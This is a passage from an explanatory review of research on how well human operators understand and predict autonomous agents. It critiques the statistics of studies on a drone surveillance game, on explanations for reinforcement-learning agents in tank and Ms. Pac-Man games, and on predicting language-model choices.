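Both methods detected the extra training. The advanced students' networks contained more of the expected links but were not significantly more similar to the expected network overall, because the similarity formula also counts links that don't match. The clearest result was that the advanced students' networks were more like each other. However, each student's score on that measure averages comparisons with the same classmates, so the scores aren't independent and the result is probably less certain than the p-value suggests.

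Some of the agreement with the expected network was probably due to chance. The reported averages imply that the expected network had about eight of 28 possible links. Students who rated the pairs at random, but produced as many links as these groups did, would match about three of the expected links. The basic group matched an average of 4.42, even though it had never read about several of the concepts. People can presumably guess from ordinary English that "heading change" is related to "route optimization".

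The ratings were also rather unstable. A student's two ratings differed for more than half of the pairs. Ten of the 24 students in the basic group and five of the 24 in the advanced group fell below the coherence threshold. The method may work better with people who have used a system than with students who have read about one for four minutes. The reported comparisons are between groups, so they don't show whether the two methods agree about individuals, such as whether the students with the best test scores also had the best networks.

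### Correcting for guessing

The test scores look respectable, at 63% and 53%, until one allows for guessing. Suppose a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, with a probability c of guessing each one correctly. Their expected score is p = k + (1 − k)c. Solving for k gives the usual correction:

k = (p − c) / (1 − c)

With true/false questions, c is 0.5. The advanced group's score becomes (0.633 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.27, and the basic group's becomes about 0.07. On this estimate, the advanced students knew roughly a quarter of the answers and the basic students knew almost none. The basic group's average is within one standard error of five correct answers, the score expected from guessing.

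The groups differed by one question, as they would if the advanced students had learned the answers to two of their four extra questions and everything else were equal. So the additional slides taught them something, but students in both groups seem to have retained little of the ten slides they had all just read.

The correction also lets researchers compare tests with different numbers of options. A score of 53% becomes 0.06 when there are two options and 0.37 when there are four. The correction assumes that people either know an answer or guess blindly, so it gives too high a score to someone who can rule out one of four options. Someone with a firm false belief can score below chance, which makes the corrected score negative. Negative scores are worth reporting because an operator who is consistently wrong needs different help from one who has no idea.

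Averages can also hide differences between people. Baer and colleagues found that less accurate explanations reduced the number of people who predicted well, rather than making everyone slightly worse. An average of 0.27 could mean that everyone knows about a quarter of the answers, or that about a quarter of the group knows all of them and the rest know none. The difference matters to a commander choosing whom to send on a mission.

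A test needs enough questions to tell individuals apart. A person who guesses on three two-choice questions gets all three right one time in eight (0.5³), so in a group of 24 guessers, about three would have perfect scores. With ten questions, a guesser scores 80% or higher about one time in 18 (56 of the 1,024 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers). With 20 questions, a guesser does so about one time in 170.

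Short tests are also unfair to people who do understand. Someone who would get 80% of all possible questions right has only about an even chance of getting three out of three (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The search game's quiz had three questions, so it can still show a difference between large groups but is a poor measure of any one pilot's understanding.

Even ten questions may be too few. In the autopilot study, scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 1.6 questions, almost exactly what guessing every answer would produce on a ten-question true/false test. So there is little sign that the test could distinguish students who understood the autopilot from lucky guessers.

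### What counts as understanding, and as a right answer?

Politowicz and colleagues designed their questions to test whether students remembered the slides, which is a reasonable check that the training worked but a narrow test of a mental model. A student can remember that an intruder's colour may cause a failure and still not expect the failure when an aircraft of that colour appears. To test for this, researchers have to put people in situations that the training didn't describe. The autopilot study had no actual autopilot, so it could not have scored predictions against the autopilot's behaviour.

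When a person wrote the agent's policy by hand, as with the search aircraft, researchers can work out the right answer from its rules. If the agent learned its policy, they can put it in the situation and see what it does. This works less well when the agent acts partly at random. If it turns left 60% of the time in one situation, a pilot who knows this and always predicts "left" will be right only 60% of the time. It is fairer to score predictions against the agent's most likely action, or to ask the pilot for probabilities.

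The right answer is harder to decide when the question is about a learned agent's goal. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward, and asked people to identify each agent's goal. It used the training reward as the right answer. This is objective, but an agent can learn something other than what its reward was supposed to teach. If an agent rewarded for survival spends most of its time eating dots, a person who answers that its goal is to eat dots is marked wrong for accurately describing its behaviour.

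Tests can also change the beliefs they are meant to measure. *Metrics for Explainable AI* reports evidence that people learn about a system by explaining it. A question can also give away the answer. For example, a pilot who reads "Does the aircraft favour a quarter only if it leads by seven targets?" learns that there might be a threshold. Researchers can reduce these effects by asking for open descriptions first, predictions next and specific facts last, without telling people whether they were right. They can also leave some participants untested until the end of the mission and check whether those participants fly differently from the rest. The guide suggests that 10 to 12 people are enough for the more laborious methods, which would leave the other participants free for this comparison.

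### Self-rated understanding

Asking operators how well they understand the agent is much easier than measuring what they can actually do, and studies of AI explanations often use such self-ratings. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that these ratings are not enough without measures of what people can do.

In the Ms. Pac-Man study, Towers and colleagues tested four kinds of explanation and found that people's ratings of their own understanding did not correlate with their accuracy for any of them. Baer and colleagues found a correlation only among people given fully correct explanations. This is a problem for using ratings as a check, because the people it is most important to identify are those given misleading explanations. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) found that satisfaction with an AI system's explanations was only weakly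 related to test scores, and that people reported being satisfied even with explanations that contained no useful information.

None of these studies involved operators on a mission, and operators might judge their own understanding more accurately after an agent has surprised them a few times. Self-ratings are also useful when researchers want to know how people feel about a system. But a pilot's claim to understand the aircraft "very well" is not evidence that the pilot can predict where it will fly next.

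## What did the surveillance-game experiment find?

Bowers and colleagues ran an experiment on *familiarization*, which is whatever teaches an operator about an agent before a mission. They compared reading about a new autonomous teammate with practising alongside it. As part of the experiment, they gave the pilots in their search game a short quiz, so their results don't depend on how well the pilots thought they understood the aircraft.

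The experiment had three groups of 20 people. The document group read a six-page model card, a document in which AI developers describe how a system works and where it falls short. The practice group flew a training round with the aircraft. The control group did neither. Everyone then flew four scored rounds with the aircraft, so the practice group flew five rounds in total and the others four.

The task resembled military work more than the players, who were students and faculty, resembled military crews. Agbeyibor, Kolb and colleagues write in *ONR-ISR* that the simulator that preceded the game was designed with US Air Force and Navy personnel to mimic standard procedures and flight paths.

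### The control modes and the quiz questions

The pilot can control the aircraft in three ways. In Auto mode, the aircraft's formulas decide what it looks for and where, using the seven-target threshold to decide when to favour a quarter of the map. In Priorities mode, the pilot makes these choices and the aircraft picks its own targets within them. In Override mode, the pilot picks a point on the map and the aircraft flies there.

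The laboratory's public code repository, gt-cec's *MAISR*, describes the same nearest-target policy, working within any limits the pilot has set.

The quiz had three questions, which covered how the aircraft plans its path and how it selects targets. The second was evidently the one about paths, because Bowers and colleagues say the practice group worked out the aircraft's path planning better than the document group did, and only the scores on that question fit this. They add that the practice group typically did not understand how the aircraft selected targets, which fits its lower scores on the other two questions.

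### The quiz results

Bowers and colleagues published each group's average score and the percentage who answered each question correctly. The practice group's percentages are possible only if 19 people answered (9 out of 19 is 47.4%), so 59 of the 60 participants seem to have taken the quiz. The counts in brackets below are calculated from the percentages. The last two rows pool the three groups, which the researchers did not do, and add a 95% confidence interval, a range of true rates reasonably compatible with the data.

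| Group | People | Average score out of 3 | Question 1 | Question 2 (path) | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 20 | 1.50 | 45.0% (9) | 75.0% (15) | 30.0% (6) |
| Document | 20 | 1.85 | 60.0% (12) | 80.0% (16) | 45.0% (9) |
| Practice | 19 | 1.84 | 47.4% (9) | 89.5% (17) | 47.4% (9) |
| All groups | 59 | 1.73 | 50.8% (30) | 81.4% (48) | 40.7% (24) |
| 95% interval | | | 38–63% | 70–89% | 29–53% |

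Both familiarized groups did better than the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.37).

The document group answered an average of 0.35 more of the three questions correctly than the control group. Assuming that each person's answers were independent of each other, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about 0.16 fewer correct answers to 0.86 more. The document may have had no benefit or may have helped readers answer nearly one more question correctly, so the result is not evidence that familiarization taught people nothing. The experiment would have needed more than 80 people in each group, about four times as many as it had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.35.

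### Were the pilots guessing?

The control group averaged 1.5 out of 3, the score expected from guessing if every question had two options. These participants may have learned nothing about the aircraft from flying four rounds with it.

The results on the separate questions don't support that conclusion. Fifteen of the 20 people in the control group got the path question right, and a group of 20 guessing at random would do that well only about one time in 50. The control group's average was at chance level because its members did well on the path question and badly on the third. Most of them apparently formed a correct belief about how the aircraft moves without any document or training round.

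Participants in all groups combined answered the other two questions correctly 54 times out of 118 (46%), which is no better than guessing if each question had two options. The document group's result is the most surprising, because its members had read a description of how the aircraft makes decisions but got only 21 of 40 right. The control group got 15 of 40 right and the practice group 18 of 38.

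Interpreting the pooled score of 41% on the third question depends on how many answer options it had, and the front page of gt-cec's repository describes the aircraft's rule but not the quiz or its options. With four options, guessing would produce 25%, and 41% would be clearly better. With three, guessing would produce 33%, which lies inside the interval. With two, 41% would be somewhat worse than guessing, though not by enough to rule out bad luck. The score could therefore mean that a fair number of pilots understood the point, or that hardly any did.

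### Other explanations for the scores

One alternative is that people tended to answer "yes". Suppose that the path question and the third question were both yes/no questions, and that the right answers were "yes" and "no" respectively. Let k be the share of people who knew each answer, and y the share of the rest who said "yes". The expected scores are then:

path question: k + (1 − k)y = 0.81

third question: k + (1 − k)(1 − y) = 0.41

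Adding the two equations gives 1 + k = 1.22, so k is 0.22 and y is about 0.76. The scores are therefore what we would see if 22% of the pilots knew each answer and about three quarters of the others said "yes" to everything. The usual correction for guessing assumes no tendency to say "yes", and it implies that about 63% of the pilots knew the answer about paths and none knew the answer to the third question. The percentages fit both accounts, even though they differ greatly on what the pilots understood. A quiz that asked about each rule twice, once with "yes" as the right answer and once with "no", would distinguish between them.

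Another possibility is that some people understood the aircraft but found a question ambiguous. For example, the answer to "Does the aircraft prefer a nearby target or a distant cluster?" depends on the control mode. By default the aircraft goes to the nearby target, but in Auto mode it will cross the map if one quarter leads by seven. A pilot who had studied the document and remembered this exception might reasonably choose the cluster and be marked wrong, while a pilot who had never heard of it would choose the nearby target and be marked right. If the quiz had questions like this, it may have penalized the people who knew most. The researchers could check by asking people to explain their answers, or by naming the control mode in every question.

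A single question can also distort a comparison between conditions, as an earlier experiment from the same laboratory shows. In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues had 28 people sit in a flight-simulator cabin and search for armed ships with an automated pilot. One version of the pilot flew a fixed search pattern, and a more complex version also steered around enemy weapons. When there were many ships to watch, 70.3% of participants passed a situation awareness question after flying with the simple version, but only 44.4% did after flying with the complex one. The researchers took this as a loss of awareness, but their sample questions for the two conditions differ. One asks how many red targets appeared, and the other asks which quarter of the search area was least populated. Some of the gap may exist because one question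 was harder than the other.

With three questions, Bowers and colleagues could not average out such quirks. Their quiz provides decent evidence that people learned something about the aircraft's path, subject to the doubt about "yes" answers. It provides very little evidence either way about whether a document or a practice round helps people understand how the aircraft chooses targets.

### How familiarization changed the way people flew

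Familiarization changed how pilots used the uncrewed aircraft. The two familiarized groups were more likely than the control group to order it to identify weapons (p = 0.021) and less likely to restrict it to identifying targets (p = 0.0007). They gave it the dangerous work, which makes sense because it was the sturdier of the two aircraft.

The document group went furthest, tending to identify targets themselves and leave the weapons entirely to the aircraft. The share of weapons that the aircraft identified did not differ significantly between groups over the whole experiment (p = 0.115), but it did in the first two rounds (p = 0.02). Familiarization therefore led people to this strategy sooner, but the control group began to adopt it after those two rounds, and by the last two rounds the groups were flying in much the same way.

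The groups also controlled the aircraft differently. All three spent over 70% of their time in Priorities mode. The document group used Override mode more than the others (p = 0.031) and Auto mode less (p = 0.025), while the practice group used Auto mode more, especially in the first two rounds (p = 0.014). The practice group later used Auto mode less and the other two modes more.

These preferences may help explain the quiz scores. Pilots spent most of the experiment outside Auto mode, so they had few chances to see the seven-target threshold take effect and little reason to learn it.

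The researchers ran about 15 statistical tests and counted each result below 0.05 as significant. With that many tests, one or two could easily fall below 0.05 by chance. Dividing 0.05 by 15 gives a stricter threshold of about 0.003, and only the finding that familiarized pilots were less likely to restrict the aircraft to targets meets it. The other differences in strategy are in the same direction and are plausible, but each is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests. The published degrees of freedom for the Auto mode tests (1 and 3) are also wrong for three groups of 20, but this is probably a reporting error, because the p-values match the correct figures.

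### Why the mission scores hardly differed

Giving the aircraft the dangerous work did not produce better scores. The control group averaged 1,275 points per round, the document group 1,287 and the practice group 1,295.

The scoring rules limited how much the strategy could earn. A pilot earned 600 points for identifying every target and up to 700 for finishing with an undamaged aircraft, so a pilot who avoided all danger could expect about 1,300. Pilots also earned a bonus for finishing early. The largest was 1,260 points for finishing 84 seconds early, or 15 points per second. At that rate, the 20-point difference between the best and worst groups is equivalent to finishing just over one second earlier.

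To earn the time bonus, the team had to identify all the weapons as well as all the targets, and the aircraft could not identify every weapon alone before time ran out. Pilots who wanted the bonus therefore had to enter some weapons' ranges themselves. Finishing 30 seconds early was worth 450 points, a net gain if the pilot lost less than about two thirds of their own aircraft's health. Many pilots misjudged this and lost more points to damage than they gained by finishing early. The best players earned both bonuses.

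Most of the pilots who avoided all risk were in the document group. Bowers and colleagues conclude that the document made people settle too firmly on a safe strategy, which kept many of them from reaching higher scores. The spread of scores fits this account, with a standard deviation of 140 points in the document group, 236 in the control group and 253 in the practice group. But this difference was not significant either (p = 0.184), and the document group had the highest average score in the final round, so any caution the document caused did not leave its readers behind by the end.

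Whether the document group was too cautious also depends on how much a fast finish is worth. The researchers set the value of a second at 15 points in the game. A commander with a real crew in one of the aircraft might well prefer the document group, which had few outstanding or disastrous rounds.

How much pilots controlled the autonomous aircraft made no significant difference to their scores. Some never sent it a command in four rounds. Seven others steered it from point to point so persistently that they neglected their own aircraft, and they often took heavy damage or failed the round. More commonly, the pilot and the autonomous aircraft each searched half the map, which produced both high and low scores. Pilots who kept the two aircraft close together tended to score poorly.

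Familiarization also did not improve situation awareness, which was similar in all three groups. The practice group reported more effort (p = 0.016) and more frustration (p = 0.027) than the others, even though its members had flown an extra round. Across the experiment, people were more frustrated when they identified more of the weapons themselves, took more damage or finished early, so the practice group's frustration may have come from a riskier style of play.

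### What pilots found useful to know

In interviews, participants said it had helped them most to know how the aircraft makes decisions and what it does better or worse than the pilot. They wanted to understand how it decides so they could predict its behaviour, and to know its strengths and weaknesses so they could divide up the work.

Strategy may have changed clearly without a change in quiz scores because the two required different knowledge. To hand over the weapons, a pilot needs to know only that the uncrewed aircraft survives damage better. The quiz covered the aircraft's path and target selection, and a pilot can be wrong about both and still assign the work sensibly.

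Most participants thought the two formulas behind Auto mode, including the rule about favouring a quarter of the map, were too complicated to use while flying. A more useful document might have said that the aircraft goes to the nearest target unless one part of the map is far more crowded than the rest. That version leaves out the exact threshold, but a pilot could remember it and act on it.

The groups also talked about the aircraft differently. Eight people in the document group repeatedly explained its actions by referring to its internal processes, compared with four in the other groups. Fifteen people in the practice group described it in terms of its behaviour, as did 11 in the control group and eight in the document group. Four people in the control group said they saw it as a black box, compared with one in each of the other groups.

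Bowers and colleagues take this to mean that the document group understood the aircraft's design more accurately and that the practice group had a less developed mental model. The interviews are weaker evidence for that than they seem. People who have just read six pages about an aircraft's decision rules will naturally use the language of those pages, whether or not they could apply the rules to a new situation. The quiz, unlike the interviews, had right answers, and the two groups scored nearly the same on it (1.85 and 1.84).

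Practice seemed to make people more willing to experiment. Many in the practice group used their training round to try Auto mode, and eight of them later called it effective, compared with two people in the other groups. Six people in the document and control groups said they hesitated to use it because they didn't understand it and didn't want to risk testing it in a scored round. For the document group, reading about Auto mode evidently didn't replace watching it once in an unscored round. Eight people in that group also said they needed a round or two of play before they could use what they had read.

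### Experience with AI did not help

Bowers and colleagues expected people with experience of AI or machine learning to do better on the quiz. In the two familiarized groups they did worse, averaging 1.45 out of 3 against 2.11 for people without such experience. In the control group, people with experience did better, averaging 1.69 against 1.14. The control group's averages imply that it had 13 people with experience and seven without, so one lucky guess among the seven would raise their average by 0.14. The researchers describe the result as a weak trend opposite to the one they expected, and the data don't support a stronger claim.

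They suggest that experienced people applied their ideas about how hand-written policies usually behave to an aircraft that did not always behave that way. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the disadvantage appeared only in people who had received a document or a training round. An ambiguous quiz could also explain it, at least for the document group, because technically minded readers would be the most likely to absorb the exceptions in the document and so choose an answer that was marked wrong.

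People without experience also had misconceptions, such as the belief that every machine-learning system keeps learning while it runs. In the flight-simulator study, Agbeyibor and colleagues found that two participants believed the automated pilot was pursuing its own goals or using its movements to make suggestions to them, although it was built to do neither. Both said they were unfamiliar with AI and had expected a highly intelligent partner. An instructor who knows that an operator holds one of these beliefs may be able to correct it in a sentence, which is a reason to ask operators what they believe before giving them a document to read.

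Experienced participants also wanted more technical detail. They found it useful to know that the aircraft followed fixed rules and which information about the game it could observe. They chose to send it after weapons 25% of the time, compared with 35% for the others, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.192).

### Should operators read, practise or do both?

Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documents about the agent, structured training with it, and time to explore freely. They also recommend that training address the misconceptions of novices and of people who know about AI.

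The interviews give reasonable support for combining the document with practice. People who read the document needed to play for a while before the information was useful, and people who practised lacked an explanation of the aircraft's behaviour. The quiz results weakly suggest the same thing, since the document group did better on the first question and the practice group did better on the path question. But the first lead would disappear if three people had answered differently, and the second if two had.

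No group in the experiment received the combination, so its benefits are a prediction. The benefits of reading the document and of practising may not add together. The document made people cautious early on, and a pilot who has already settled on a safe strategy might use a practice round to rehearse it instead of exploring. Practising first might work better, because the pilot would then read the document with questions about moves they had seen. The experiment also can't separate the effects of structured training from those of free exploration, because the practice group had a single training round and many of its members used it to experiment.

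Whether familiarization is worthwhile also depends on how long the operator will work with the agent. The groups differed most in their first two rounds, about eight minutes of flying, after which the control group largely caught up in strategy. Those eight minutes may matter a great deal if the first mission is dangerous. The experiment gives little reason to expect that six pages or one practice round would make a lasting difference for an operator who will spend months with the same aircraft and can tolerate some early mistakes.

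## How well can people infer a learned agent's goals and target choices?

The search aircraft's rules fitted into a six-page document because programmers had written them. An agent trained by *reinforcement learning* has no written rules to copy. Its developers decide which outcomes earn points, and the agent tries actions over thousands of rounds and adjusts its choices to earn more. Nobody decides whether it will prefer a nearby target to a large one. Any such preference is stored in the numbers of a neural network, and the developers may have to find it by watching the agent, much as an operator would.

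In experiments with agents like this, people have often grasped the general aim and still failed to predict the next choice.

### Action values, reward bars and saliency maps

Many learned agents estimate an *action value*, written Q(s, a), for each action a that they could take in a situation s. It is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its usual policy afterwards:

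Q(s, a) = expected value of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

Here r₁ is the reward for the action itself, r₂ the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, 100 points earned two decisions later count as 81. The agent takes the action with the highest value.

A person who saw these values would know which action the agent preferred, but not why. *Reward decomposition* splits each value by type of reward, such as points for destroying enemies and penalties for harm to friends. With one part for each reward type c, the parts add up to the whole:

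Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Suppose an agent can attack a big fort or a small one. The big fort scores 120 points for damage to enemies, minus 50 for expected harm to friends later, for a total of 70. The small fort scores 80 minus 5, or 75, so the agent attacks it. The totals show only that the agent narrowly prefers the small fort. The parts, which researchers usually draw as bars, show that it gave up 40 points of damage to enemies to avoid 45 points of expected harm to friends.

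A *saliency map* is a picture of the agent's input that is brighter where a change would affect the agent's estimates more. One way to make the map is to alter one object at a time, for example by turning an enemy into a friend, and measure how much the action value changes. The map shows the size of the effect but not its direction. A bright spot for a fort's health shows that health affects the estimate, but not whether the agent prefers strong forts or weak ones.

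### Describing a learned agent

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested both kinds of explanation on 124 people at Oregon State University. They excluded computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course, but 78% of participants had played at least ten hours of real-time strategy games.

The agent controlled a tank in the middle of a map, with one object in each of the four quarters, and had to attack one of the objects. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies took damage. Once it destroyed an object, it moved to a new map with its remaining health. It had trained on 30,000 games.

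All participants worked through the same 14 decisions. For each one, they clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack and gave their reasons. They then saw what it did, along with saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither, depending on their group. After the last decision, they described in their own words how the agent worked.

A longer account of the experiment, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), gives the marking scheme. A description earned 25% for each of four ideas: that the agent acts consistently, that it maximizes its score, that it attacks enemies and not friends, and that it prefers large, healthy targets. Descriptions also gained a few points for smaller insights and lost some for misconceptions.

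People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). Seeing only one of the two did not lead to significantly better descriptions than seeing neither. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars did better than those who hadn't (p = 0.012), while the benefit of saliency maps was less certain (p = 0.086).

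Only 46 of the 124 participants said that the agent was trying to maximize its score, and 36 of those had seen reward bars. The published statistics imply that 62 people saw the bars and 62 didn't, so the rates were about 58% and 16%. Some of that gap may reflect people repeating the tutorial, which had described the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score and so could easily have led them to write that the AI wants a high score.

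Repetition can't explain the most impressive answers. Eight people, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed a flaw in the agent that the researchers call paranoia. During training, the agent sometimes acted at random in order to explore, so it sometimes attacked its friends, and its action values came to include the expected penalties for these accidents. The researchers then switched off the random moves, but the values stayed the same. The trained agent apparently never attacked a friend unless it had no other choice, yet its value estimates, even for many attacks on enemies, still included large penalties for attacking friends later. No one had specified or intended this, and a person who knew only the scoring rules would have had no reason to suspect it.

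### Predicting its next target

A random guess among the four objects would be right 25% of the time. This is a low baseline, because anyone who realized that the agent attacks enemies could rule out the friendly objects. One map had only one enemy, and nearly everyone predicted that the agent would attack it. At four of the 14 decisions, at least 75% of the people who were given no explanation predicted correctly.

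On other decisions, every group scored 25% or less. Two of these involved several similar enemies, and the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest. On one of them, all 32 people who had seen only reward bars were wrong. Random guessing would produce that result only about one time in 10,000, so they evidently shared a false belief. One of them explained the choice as the fort with the lowest health.

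The fourth decision also misled most people. An enemy tank was threatening a friendly city, and the agent attacked a different enemy. Of the participants, 77% predicted wrongly, 15% (19 people) predicted correctly, and the rest presumably ran out of time. The agent ignored tanks unless a tank was the only enemy on the map, possibly because the six types of reward it had learned from covered forts, towns and cities but not tanks. Many participants expected it to attack the tank because the tank was weak or because it endangered the friendly city.

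Reward bars seem to have helped. Thirteen of the 19 people who were right had seen them, and the two groups with bars did best on all three decisions that involved an enemy tank. Bars may be most useful when a choice looks strange because the agent values something less than a person would.

At three decisions, people who had seen both explanations made the least accurate predictions, and people who had seen neither made the most accurate. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to overload, and there is decent evidence that people were overloaded. The full display had 24 reward bars with five saliency maps for each. It added more time than the bars alone and the maps alone added together, and people using it ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten for the other three groups combined.

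The evidence that overload lowered accuracy is weaker. If the four groups had ranked in random order each time, this pattern would still appear at three or more of the 14 decisions about one time in ten.

No group clearly improved over the 14 decisions, even though everyone saw the agent's actual choice after each prediction. However, everyone saw the decisions in the same order, and some were far harder than others, so a run of hard maps near the end could have hidden some learning. Still, 14 examples were not enough to make people's predictions reliable.

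### Why good descriptions did not bring good predictions

A participant with a better general account of the agent can still make a worse prediction, as happened at the sixth decision. One participant, who had seen no explanations, correctly predicted the target, reasoning that it had the lowest health of all the enemies. Another, who had seen both explanations, chose the wrong target and remarked that the agent attacks enemies with more health. Under the marking scheme, the second belief earned marks because a preference for healthy targets was one of the four main ideas, while the first lost marks.

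Both beliefs roughly summarized a policy that depends on several factors. The agent tended to favour healthy enemies because they offered more points, but its own health and the expected harm to friends could outweigh that. To predict a close decision, a person needs to know how much each factor matters. The answer "It maximizes its score" is true and earns a quarter of the marks, but it applies to nearly any agent trained this way and doesn't show which target the agent will choose.

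The two tests also seem to draw on different abilities. Among people who saw no explanations, those with gaming experience tended to write better descriptions (a correlation of 0.44) but were hardly any better at prediction (0.09).

Explanations may also have drawn attention away from the map. People who saw only reward bars cited the current state of the game in about nine of their 14 predictions, compared with nearly 12 for people who saw no explanation. The reward-bar group more often tried to picture the next set of bars and infer the action from it. This approach is sensible, but it requires people to estimate several numbers that a neural network computes. Anderson and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the bars helped people predict the agent overall.

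Timing also matters, because people made each prediction before they saw the explanation for that decision and had to apply what they had learned from other maps. They wrote their descriptions at the end, after seeing every explanation. An operator in the field usually has to predict a decision before seeing an explanation for it.

### Learning from selected examples

A trainer can show people well-chosen examples of what an agent does instead of explaining its numbers. HIGHLIGHTS (Amir and Amir, 2018) is a program that picks short clips of important moments from recordings of an agent. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes these as moments where the chosen action had a big impact on the outcome. For example, the program would leave out a stretch of empty road, where a driver could do almost anything safely,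 and show a near miss instead.

People who watched HIGHLIGHTS summaries judged agents' abilities more accurately than people who watched other selections of clips, and a version that chose more varied moments improved accuracy further. But judging an agent's ability is different from predicting its next move. *I Don't Think So* (2021) also points out that agents of very different ability may behave alike at the moments HIGHLIGHTS selects, which would make their summaries look similar.

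*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) tested prediction more directly with a simulated self-driving car. The car's objective was a weighted sum of features, such as its distance from another car, its acceleration and its progress towards its goal. The weights determined whether it would speed up and merge in front of another car or brake and merge behind. On an empty road, the car drives the same way under many different weights, so the viewer learns little about the weights.

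A program chose the examples that should most help a viewer infer the right weights by Bayes' rule, given an assumption about the viewer. For a perfect reasoner, one example was enough, because every other set of weights would have produced a slightly different path. Real viewers can't see such small differences, and examples chosen for a viewer who rules out only visibly different paths worked better than the single example (p = 0.025).

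In the first experiment, 161 of the 191 people recruited online passed an attention check and were kept. After watching the examples, they saw six new traffic situations and chose the car's likely path from four options. Their score combined correctness with confidence, so a confident mistake lowered it more than a hesitant one.

Performance depended on whether people had seen each of the car's strategies, and was almost uncorrelated with the number of examples (0.03). People who had seen the car merge in front but never behind did worse on cases where it merged behind than people who had seen neither, apparently because they concluded that it always merged in front. A count of helpful examples that allowed for this had a correlation of 0.83 with average performance, but the researchers devised the count after looking at the results, so that figure is probably too high.

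Huang and colleagues then recruited 63 more people to test the idea. Examples that suited an imperfect viewer and covered every strategy did significantly better than a random selection of drives (p = 0.049). Examples that covered every strategy but were otherwise random did not (p = 0.159), nor had examples chosen for an imperfect viewer without full coverage (p = 0.23). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct the one significant result for the number of comparisons they made. The evidence for planned examples is therefore promising but weak. The warning about one-sided examples is more convincing, because people would naturally make the mistake it describes.

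People may also learn from examples either by working out the agent's objective and reasoning from it, or by expecting the agent to repeat what it did in similar situations. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, found that people's approach varied with the context, and that examples chosen to suit their approach could improve their performance. An unusual case that exposes a trade-off can teach someone who infers objectives, but someone who relies on similar cases needs examples close to the situations they will face.

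### Have newer studies found the same?

The closest recent test is the Ms. Pac-Man study by Towers and colleagues. Its 100 participants chose the agent's goal from four options: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

| Explanation | What people saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Similar situation | A video of the agent's play from a similar moment in training | 53.0% |
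| Reward forecast | The rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Next action | A sentence describing the agent's next move | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | The parts of the screen that most influenced the agent | 22.5% |

Only the video explanation helped people do better than guessing on all four goals. Even with the video, more people thought the dot-eating agent was pursuing pills and ghosts (46) than identified its goal correctly (41). The reward forecast worked well only for the agent that was trying to lose a life, which people identified half the time. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people could recognize it by the minus sign.

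People did worst with saliency maps, and their most popular answer was wrong for each of the four goals. They seem to have assumed that the agent would attend to whatever a human player with the same goal would, but it didn't. Similarly, in the tank game, saliency maps alone did not significantly improve people's descriptions.

Towers and colleagues note that two earlier studies of agents with different rewards also found poor accuracy, so the broad result has held up across several games and types of explanation. The more specific findings from the tank game are less secure. The Ms. Pac-Man study showed people one kind of explanation at a time, so it could not test whether reward bars and saliency maps work better together, and it did not follow the same people as they became familiar with one agent.

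Some newer explanations do help people predict what an agent will do. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), people watched part of an agent's path, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again. Explanations written by a language model raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 4 to 18, depending on the comparison, and did about as well as explanations by human experts. But people read these explanations just before they answered, whereas in the tank game they had to apply old explanations to a new map. An operator would get the same benefit only if the agent gave an explanation before every move and the operator had time to read it.

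Teams of agents add a further difficulty because each agent's most likely plan, taken alone, may not be what the team does together. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested summaries of several learned agents on 20 people. Participants answered questions about coordination better when the summary showed how the agents' tasks fitted together than when it showed each agent's most likely sequence of tasks separately.

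### Predicting language models

Unlike the tank, agents built on language models can give reasons when people ask, but this has not yet made them much easier to predict. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. They were right 61.4% of the time without the model's explanations and 63.4% of the time with them. With so few people, the two-point difference could easily be chance.

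*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) reports a larger experiment on what people assume before they have seen a model act. In it, 300 people made choices in nine economic problems and then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on a user's behalf, with a bonus for accurate predictions. The chatbot was GPT-4o, now an older model.

In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to what people had chosen themselves than to what the model chose. One problem was a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. People had cooperated 57% of the time and expected the model to cooperate 51% of the time, but it cooperated only 10% of the time. In one gamble, people staked an average of 32 tokens out of 100 and expected the model to stake 36, but it staked 12.

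People also projected their own preferences onto the model. Those who gave more money away expected it to be more generous, even in a problem they hadn't faced themselves. This supports the suggestion that operators start by assuming an agent will do what they would do in its place. Even if newer models choose more as people expect, this bias would remain, because people with different preferences made different predictions about the same model.

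Experience with AI tools did not make people's predictions more accurate. Everyday use may give little relevant feedback, since someone who asks a chatbot for help with an email never finds out how it would gamble. He and colleagues also gave no feedback during the experiment, so their results show how accurate people's initial predictions are, but not how quickly people would correct them after watching the model choose.

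## Can operators anticipate an agent's route, and do displays of its plan help?

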